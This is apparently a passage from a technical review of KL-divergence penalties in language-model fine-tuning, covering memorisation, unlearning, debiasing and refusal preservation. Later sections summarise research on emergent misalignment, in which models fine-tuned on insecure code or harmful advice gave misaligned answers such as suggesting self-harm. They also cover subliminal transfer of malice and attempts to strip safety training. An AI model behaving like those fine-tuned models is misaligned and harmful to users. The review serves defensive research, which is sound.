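- STABLE, which rejects updates that move the outputs too far, reached 2.90.

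Reverse KL prevented much less forgetting than forward KL, but the two performed almost equally on the new task. The benefit on the new task seems to require only some limit on how far the outputs move.

In principle, a full penalty should protect against memorisation better than a masked one. Suppose a model trains on customer-service letters, one of which contains an order number. The base model reasonably gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 at the next position, but fine-tuning teaches it the digit in the letter. With the masked penalty, the probability of that digit can rise to 0.99 without incurring any penalty, as long as the other nine stay equally likely. With the full penalty and λ = 1, it can rise only to 0.55.

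Now suppose the model is given a new letter that is similar enough to produce the same predictions but has an unrelated order number. The table gives the average cross-entropy on the new digit.

| Model | Memorised digit | Each other digit | Cross-entropy on a new letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Full KL, λ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.76 |
| Masked KL, memorised to 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 6.12 |

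The full penalty limits this damage. At the mixed target, every token keeps at least λ/(1 + λ) of its base probability, so cross-entropy on any token is at most log(1 + 1/λ) higher than the base model's, or 0.69 higher for λ = 1. The masked penalty has no such limit, because it allows the combined probability of the non-target tokens to shrink towards zero.

This calculation covers only one position. The earlier calculation for two continuations showed that when similar contexts have different continuations in the training data, the masked penalty restricts the model almost as much as the full one. Xu and colleagues' three-pass runs may also have ended before the difference between the penalties could matter. That difference should be easiest to detect after many passes over a small dataset full of names and numbers, where memorisation is most likely. If the full penalty did clearly better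 there, developers would have to choose between letting the model learn individual tokens freely and protecting against memorisation.

### Speech recognition with little data

Speech researchers used the full KL penalty to deal with small datasets more than a decade before TMKL. A speech recogniser trained on many people often works better for one speaker after further training on that person's voice, but developers may have only a few recordings. *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2013) addressed this problem in networks that estimate which of several thousand small units of speech is being spoken. Its penalty keeps the adapted network's probabilities for these units close to the original network's.

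The loss differs from the full KL penalty used for language models only in scale. *Empirical Evaluation of Speaker Adaptation on DNN based Acoustic Model* (2018) gives it in the mixed-target form described earlier.

Later papers give the same reason for using the penalty. *Speaker Adaptation for Attention-Based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2019) applies it to a recogniser that generates its transcript one word or word piece at a time, much as a language model does. With very little speech from the new speaker, such a model "can easily get overfitted to the adaptation data". *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020), an overview of the field, also presents the KL penalty as a way to prevent overfitting.

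The strongest result comes from *Regularized Sequence-Level Deep Neural Network Model Adaptation* (2015), which compared eight ways of adapting a speech recogniser. Regularisation was critical both when training scored short slices of audio separately and when it scored whole sequences. Adaptation aims to improve recognition of new speech from the same source, so this result is more relevant to overfitting as defined here than most of the language-model evidence. But a lower error rate on new speech doesn't by itself show that the unregularised model fitted its training recordings too closely.

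Like the KL penalty, an L2 penalty towards the original weights works as a regulariser for speech. Liao, at Google, found that it improved generalisation. Adaptation itself brought significant gains for smaller networks but little for the largest ones.

The penalty also suits speech adaptation unusually well because the original recogniser already does the same task for other speakers, so most of its predictions for a new speaker are useful. When a language model is learning recent news or invented biographies, its original predictions are much less useful, and keeping it close to them may prevent learning as well as overfitting.

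*DNN adaptation by automatic quality estimation of ASR hypotheses* (2017) notes that researchers usually choose the penalty weight and the learning rate together, using a separate development set. A comparison of TMKL with ordinary fine-tuning would be fairer if the settings for both methods were chosen this way. In their sweeps, Xu and colleagues instead vary the rank or learning rate and keep λ at 1.

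### Penalties without a base model

Two common regularisers resemble the full KL penalty but replace the base model with a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. Label smoothing takes a small share ε of the target's weight and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary. This is the same as adding a forward KL penalty from the uniform distribution, with λ = ε/(1 − ε). A confidence penalty rewards high entropy in the model's predictions, which is the same as adding a reverse KL penalty towards the uniform distribution.

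Both discourage the extreme confidence that often comes with overfitting, but neither preserves the base model's probabilities for the alternatives. Suppose the base model divides its probability equally between "divide", "let" and "we" after "Now,", and the next word in the training text is "divide". With ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, label smoothing gives "let" a target probability of less than one in a million, the same as any nonsense token. Mixing in the base model's distribution with the same weight gives "let" a target probability of 0.033.

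A uniform reference could therefore reduce overconfidence on the training text without helping much when a new text continues with "let". Zhu and colleagues' tool-use experiments, described earlier, tested label smoothing on unseen examples of the new task, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the models without smoothing had overfitted.

### Weighting tokens by the base model's predictions

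Another approach uses the base model to set how much to learn from each token. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning overfits because it forces the model to fit tokens that its pretraining hardly supports. One version of their method multiplies each token's loss by the frozen base model's probability for that token. The other keeps a target token only if the tokens no more likely than it together hold at least half of the base model's probability, and weights all the kept targets equally.

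Neither version penalises changes in the non-target distribution, and most of the experiments don't measure overfitting. In the main maths and code experiments, the models made a single pass over the data, so they had little opportunity to memorise examples. The tests were also mostly separate benchmarks. For example, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,400 school maths problems cut its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 21.0% to 9.5%. These benchmarks come from different sources than the training problems, so this serious failure to generalise isn't overfitting in the sense used here.

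The medical experiment comes closer to a test of overfitting, because one of its tests uses questions from the same source as the training data. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B for one pass on 100,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and measured the model's accuracy on MedMCQA's test questions.

| Method | Accuracy on MedMCQA test questions |
|---|---|
| Base model | 33.8% |
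| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.7% |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 30.8% |
| ASFT (Dynamic Fine-Tuning with a full KL penalty) | 39.3% |
| PriFT, weighted by probability | 37.0% |
| PriFT, selected tokens only | 39.8% |

Adding the KL penalty to Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised accuracy by 8.5 points, from below the base model to well above it. Underfitting is a more likely explanation for the original drop than overfitting, so the gain doesn't show that the penalty reduces overfitting. Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives little weight to the targets that the base model rated lowest, and on held-out medical examples their probability fell towards zero during training. A model that barely learns such tokens would probably get many training questions wrong too. Ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't have this problem, improved on the base model.

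In another experiment in the same paper, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model using the predictions of a 7-billion-parameter one. When the loss included only the target token, weighted by the larger model's probability for it, average accuracy was 30.4%. Adding the larger model's non-target probabilities at full weight reduced accuracy to 11.8%, which might seem to count against preserving the non-target distribution.

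But unlike TMKL, this loss has no ordinary cross-entropy term and doesn't rescale the non-target probabilities, so they compete with the target. At full weight, it trains the smaller model to copy the larger one, which scored only 21.0% under the same random sampling. The target-only loss instead pushes the model towards certainty in the training text. The result shows that copying this teacher was a poor way to learn maths, and the researchers present it only as a diagnostic.

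### Lost diversity

After fine-tuning, models often give more similar answers when asked the same question several times. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute this partly to forgetting and partly to overfitting to the most common patterns in the new data. They fine-tuned six general models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, and measured the overlap between several answers to each prompt. They also used a language model to rate the answers' quality from 0 to 5.

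Ordinary fine-tuning made Mistral-12B's short stories more alike, raising their overlap score from 11.4 to 22.5, but it also raised their quality score from 3.9 to 4.8. The other models showed the same pattern, except for Qwen3-8B, whose stories already overlapped a lot before fine-tuning.

Klypa and Cherednichenko also tested GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation), a 2024 loss designed to preserve diversity. It kept Mistral's overlap down to 14.3, with a quality score of 4.6. They prove that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy computed on a sharpened copy of the model's predictions. Sharpening raises each probability to a power above 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1.

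This makes the gradient for a token shrink sooner during training. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative has 0.1. Squaring and rescaling turns these into 0.988 and 0.012. The upward push on the target's logit is then 0.012, compared with 0.1 under ordinary cross-entropy, so the alternative is more likely to keep some probability after a short training run. However, GEM has no term for the base model, and protects whichever alternatives are still probable under the current model.

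Their own loss, which adds extra weight for targets the model predicts poorly, reduced Mistral's overlap further, to 12.7. This loss, GEM and cross-entropy all gave about the same accuracy on two factual benchmarks, so the differences in diversity didn't come with a visible difference in factual knowledge.

None of these measurements can detect overfitting. Detecting it would require comparing the models' predictions on Alpaca's training examples with their predictions on unseen ones. A model can also lose diversity without overfitting. If most of the example answers have the same structure and tone, learning that style makes the model's answers more alike while improving its predictions of unseen answers from the same collection.

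## When the base model's preferences should or should not be kept

A KL penalty preserves the base model's preferences whether they are good or bad. Developers who adapt a chat model to medical text usually want it to keep following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. But developers who want to remove private information or correct a bias are trying to change some of the preferences the penalty preserves.

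### Instruction following and refusals

Xu and colleagues repeated their biomedical experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with instruction and safety training. They measured instruction following with IFEval, conversation quality with MT-Bench (a language model's rating out of 10) and the refusal rate on 100 prompts from the XSTest test suite. The ranges cover four LoRA variants, with three seeds each.

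| Measure | Base model | Change with cross-entropy | Change with TMKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 45.2 | −4.1 to −5.5 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| MT-Bench | 6.55 | −0.65 to −0.88 | −0.05 to −0.10 |
| Refusal rate | 98.0% | −11.0 to −16.0 points | −0.2 to −0.8 points |

TMKL prevented at least 84% of each loss, but the refusal figure is hard to interpret. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, which a model should answer, and 200 unsafe ones, which it should refuse. Xu and colleagues treat a lower refusal rate as worse, which makes sense for unsafe prompts, but their table describes the figure as the refusal rate on safe prompts. A model that refused 98% of those would be almost useless, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) measured a rate of 2% for Qwen3-8B, a later model in the same family.

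The base model's 98% could be the share of unsafe prompts it refused, in which case ordinary fine-tuning made it comply with more dangerous requests, or the share of safe prompts it answered, in which case fine-tuning made it refuse more harmless ones. TMKL kept the model close to its starting point under either reading, but only the first would be evidence that TMKL protects against dangerous answers.

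Reporting refusal rates on both safe and unsafe prompts catches failures that one rate alone can miss. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B to refuse in a psychologically informed way cut its refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 59% to 17%. The fine-tuned model refused only 3.6% of the safe prompts, so a test with safe prompts alone would have missed the drop.

### A penalty on safety-related tokens

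A narrower penalty might protect refusals while leaving most of the vocabulary free to change. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, apply forward KL to just 50 tokens associated with safe answers. Their method, PACT, chooses the tokens before fine-tuning:

1. Have Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer a set of harmful questions.
2. At each position in its answers, take the probability it gives each token and subtract the probability given by Qwen2.5-7B, the version without instruction tuning.
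3. Average these differences for each token and keep the 50 tokens with the highest averages.

The top ten of the 50 tokens include "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "I", "or", "but" and a comma. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested the list by changing the logits of all 50 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding 5 to each logit cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the same change to random tokens made little difference. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%, so most of the model's safe answers didn't depend on them. The test used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether the boosted model could still answer ordinary questions.

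During fine-tuning, PACT multiplies the base model's probability for each listed token by that token's average difference from step 3, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The penalty is the forward KL divergence from this weighted distribution to the fine-tuned model's distribution over the same tokens. Unlike TMKL's penalty, it usually isn't zero when the two models are identical. If the base model gives "cannot" and "or" equal probability but "cannot" has twice the weight, the penalty pushes their ratio towards 2 to 1. PACT therefore makes some safety-related tokens more likely than they were in the base model. PACT also keeps the target token in the comparison, so it can oppose learning a common word such as "I".

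PACT also corrects a weakness in the reference. The base model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request when the start of a helpful answer follows it. PACT therefore mixes the base model's logits with a second set, which the base model computes from the answer so far without the request. The formula gives the second set a weight between 0.27 and 0.73 early in the answer, and this weight fades later. TMKL and LP-SFT lack this correction, so their reference may be less reliable on harmful examples.

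Wang, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 4,500 ordinary examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. The last three columns show how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, succeeded.

| Model and task | Task accuracy: cross-entropy → PACT | Harmful: base model | Harmful: cross-entropy | Harmful: PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 81.7% → 80.9% | 7.0% | 94.5% | 29.5% |
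| Qwen2.5-7B, sentiment | 95.9% → 92.8% | 7.0% | 95.0% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 89.9% → 89.1% | 7.0% | 95.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 75.6% → 75.8% | 9.5% | 87.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths | 46.4% → 44.2% | 16.0% | 77.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, maths | 75.7% → 79.8% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 14.5% |

Correcting the reference added the most to this protection, and the short list added little. On the news task, a full KL penalty cut the success rate from 95.0% to 73.0%. The rate fell to 69.0% when the penalty was limited to the 50 tokens, to 51.5% when those tokens were also weighted, and to 10.5% when the reference was also corrected. Wang, Shi and colleagues added these components one at a time, so they have no result for a full KL penalty with the corrected reference. The full penalty had the highest task accuracy of all the versions (89.3%), so there is no sign that constraining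 the whole vocabulary held back learning.

When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning hardly affected safety. The HarmBench rate was 8.0%, compared with 7.0% for the base model, and the rates on two other safety tests fell slightly. With PACT, the HarmBench rate was 6.0%, but task accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.6%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews earlier work in which harmless data weakened refusals, even with LoRA. Training settings may explain some of the difference, since Xu and colleagues used a learning rate about 17 times that of Wang, Shi and colleagues, and a LoRA rank eight times theirs.

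### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to write code with hidden security flaws and then suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

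Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned with and without a full KL penalty (λ = 0.1). Each training set contained 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. A language model judged the answers. The table gives the share that were coherent but clearly misaligned, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Training data | General questions | Questions like the training data |
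|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

The penalty removed 90% to 92% of the misalignment on general questions, though each figure comes from a single run. It also removed 31% to 62% of the bad answers on the subject the model was trained on. Kaczér and colleagues count that as a drawback, because they use those answers to measure how well the model can still learn from a customer's data.

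The drawback was clearer on a harmless task, in which Kaczér and colleagues trained the model to simplify algebra with swapped operator meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped operators. With the penalty, accuracy was 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The penalty may have been stronger than its weight (λ = 0.1) suggests, or it may have slowed learning so much that training ended too soon. The ceiling on the target's probability doesn't explain such a complete failure, because at this weight the ceiling is at least 0.91 for a forward penalty.

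The same penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it, and it was also higher with the penalty in repeated runs. The answers were copied from a given text, so this task may have required less change to the model's predictions than redefining the plus sign.

Kaczér and colleagues got better overall results by mixing in 5% of general instruction data. They chose examples that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. This removed 94% of the misalignment on average and didn't reduce learning on the swapped-operator task. However, 11% to 15% of the model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 0.5% to 2.3% under the KL penalty.

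Another alternative is to constrain the network's internal activity instead of its outputs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified 20 internal features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could switch misaligned behaviour on and off. Their penalty applies only when fine-tuning pushes these features in the harmful direction. Across six training subjects, it removed 93% of the emergent misalignment and reduced performance on the trained task by 4%. A KL penalty, tested at a range of strengths, removed less misalignment at comparable task performance. However, misalignment gradually returned under the internal penalty when training continued for more passes.

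All of these experiments used full KL. A masked penalty might interfere less with the training task but also protect less, because learning bad advice largely means raising the probability of the tokens in that advice. Neither Xu and colleagues nor the LP-SFT paper tested this.

A penalty may also be unnecessary. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early avoided it while keeping over 90% of task performance. Where early stopping wasn't possible, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

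The size of the effect also depends on details of the data and scoring. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced an apparently instant recovery from misalignment largely to differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. A 90% reduction in one set-up may therefore not carry over to another.

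Misaligned behaviour can spread through training data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to be malicious and had it write sequences of numbers. After a second copy of the model was trained on these numbers, 29.6% of its answers were misaligned. They reduced this to 6.5%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task, by penalising the model when its probabilities for a fixed set of test answers moved in the direction associated with malice. This penalty checks for the unwanted behaviour directly, whereas TMKL and LP-SFT depend on it being visible in the training text.

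### Changing a policy or correcting a bias

Xu and colleagues warn against using TMKL unchanged for unlearning, debiasing, safety retraining or policy changes, because it would entrench the preferences the developer wants to remove. They suggest a learned gate that weakens the penalty at certain positions or on certain topics, but haven't tested one. They describe the gate as a version of TMKL with the factor 1 − q restored. That factor depends only on the base model's confidence in the target, so it wouldn't identify the right positions by itself.

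How far the warning applies depends on the training examples. Suppose a chat model refuses too many harmless medical questions, and a developer fine-tunes it on helpful answers. At the start of an answer, the base model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "I", which leads to "I can't help with that", and 0.05 each to "Sure" and "Here". The table shows the probability of "I" when training has minimised the loss, using the earlier calculation with λ = 1 for several continuations.

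| Openings in the training answers | Cross-entropy | Full KL | Masked KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Sure" | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Half "Sure", half "Here" | 0 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

If every training answer starts with "Sure", the masked penalty doesn't hinder the new policy at this position. If some start with "Sure" and others with "Here", each of these tokens reaches a probability of only about 0.31 with the masked penalty and 0.28 with the full one, so "I" remains the most likely token. A model that always chooses its most likely token would still refuse. Giving all the training answers the same opening would avoid this, although the same problem could arise later in the answer.

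Debiasing usually aims to balance several continuations. Suppose the base model gives "she" 0.8, "he" 0.1 and "they" 0.1 after "The nurse said that", and the new text uses "she" and "he" equally often. With λ = 1, the model's probabilities settle at 0.65 for "she" and 0.30 for "he" under the full penalty, and at about 0.53 and 0.36 under the masked penalty. The masked penalty therefore allows most of the correction but preserves part of the bias.

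The calculation also casts doubt on Xu and colleagues' expectation that TMKL would help resist deliberate attempts to remove safety training. If an attacker's examples all start with "Sure", any resistance would have to come from other token positions, through the shared weights.

Removing the penalty altogether can let a new policy spread to prompts it was not meant for. In *Safety for Whom?*, training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests raised its refusal rate on those requests from 9% to 85%, but also raised its refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts from 2% to 74%. Applying the penalty to ordinary prompts but not political ones might have limited this side effect, so a penalty gated by topic is worth testing.

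### Removing memorised text

Unlearning is meant to make a model forget particular text, such as a person's address. It needs a different loss from ordinary fine-tuning, because training on the address with cross-entropy would make the model more likely to produce it. But unlearning doesn't necessarily require changing the non-target distribution.

*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lowers only the logit of the token to be forgotten. It subtracts a constant γ from that logit in the original model's output, applies the softmax, and trains the model to match the result. If the original model gives a memorised surname 0.90 and two alternatives 0.06 and 0.04, then with γ = 3 the new probabilities are about 0.31, 0.41 and 0.28. The surname is no longer the most likely token, but the alternatives keep their ratio of 3 to 2. The masked KL divergence from the original model is therefore zero,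 so a masked penalty wouldn't oppose this kind of unlearning.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, using passages that models in its family had memorised. With γ = 3, a measure of how much memorised text the model reproduced fell from 0.202 to 0.111, while the MAUVE score for similarity to human text fell only from 0.718 to 0.674. With γ = 10, the memorisation measure fell to 0.019, but MAUVE dropped to 0.450. Keeping the alternatives in proportion at the trained positions thus didn't prevent damage to the model's other writing.

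*Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to keep the model's preferences among non-target tokens during unlearning. The ideal result of unlearning is a model that never saw the unwanted text. If that text was a small part of the training data and similar to the rest, such a model's predictions for the other tokens should be close to the current model's. The method therefore lowers the target token's probability to one over the vocabulary size and leaves the other logits unchanged. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, it balanced forgetting the chosen articles and retaining other knowledge better than UNDIAL did.

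This reasoning fails when an alternative token reveals the same information. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) notes that lowering one token's probability can raise that of a synonym. Suppose a model gives "horror" 0.80 and "Gothic" 0.15 as an author's genre. Removing "horror" and rescaling the other tokens in proportion raises "Gothic" to 0.75, so the model still reveals roughly what the author writes. *ReLearn* (2025) reports a similar case in Llama 2, where suppressing the most likely token promoted the second, which could also lead to a sensitive answer. This is less of a problem for a memorised phone number, because the remaining digits needn't give any clue to the right one.

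PALU, Zhai and colleagues' method, deliberately changes the non-target distribution at the start of each sensitive phrase by pushing the logits of the original model's most likely tokens towards the same value. It ignores the rest of the phrase and applies a full forward KL penalty at ordinary positions. This is close to the gate that Xu and colleagues propose, except that in PALU a separate language model marks the sensitive phrases in advance.

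PALU was tested by making Llama-3.1-8B forget facts about some of 200 invented authors. On a forgetting score that is 1 for a model that never saw those facts, PALU reached 0.92 and the best competing method 0.72. With PALU, the model's general usefulness score fell from 0.628 to 0.616. These results support using different losses at sensitive and ordinary positions, but the comparison didn't include UNDIAL or a masked penalty.
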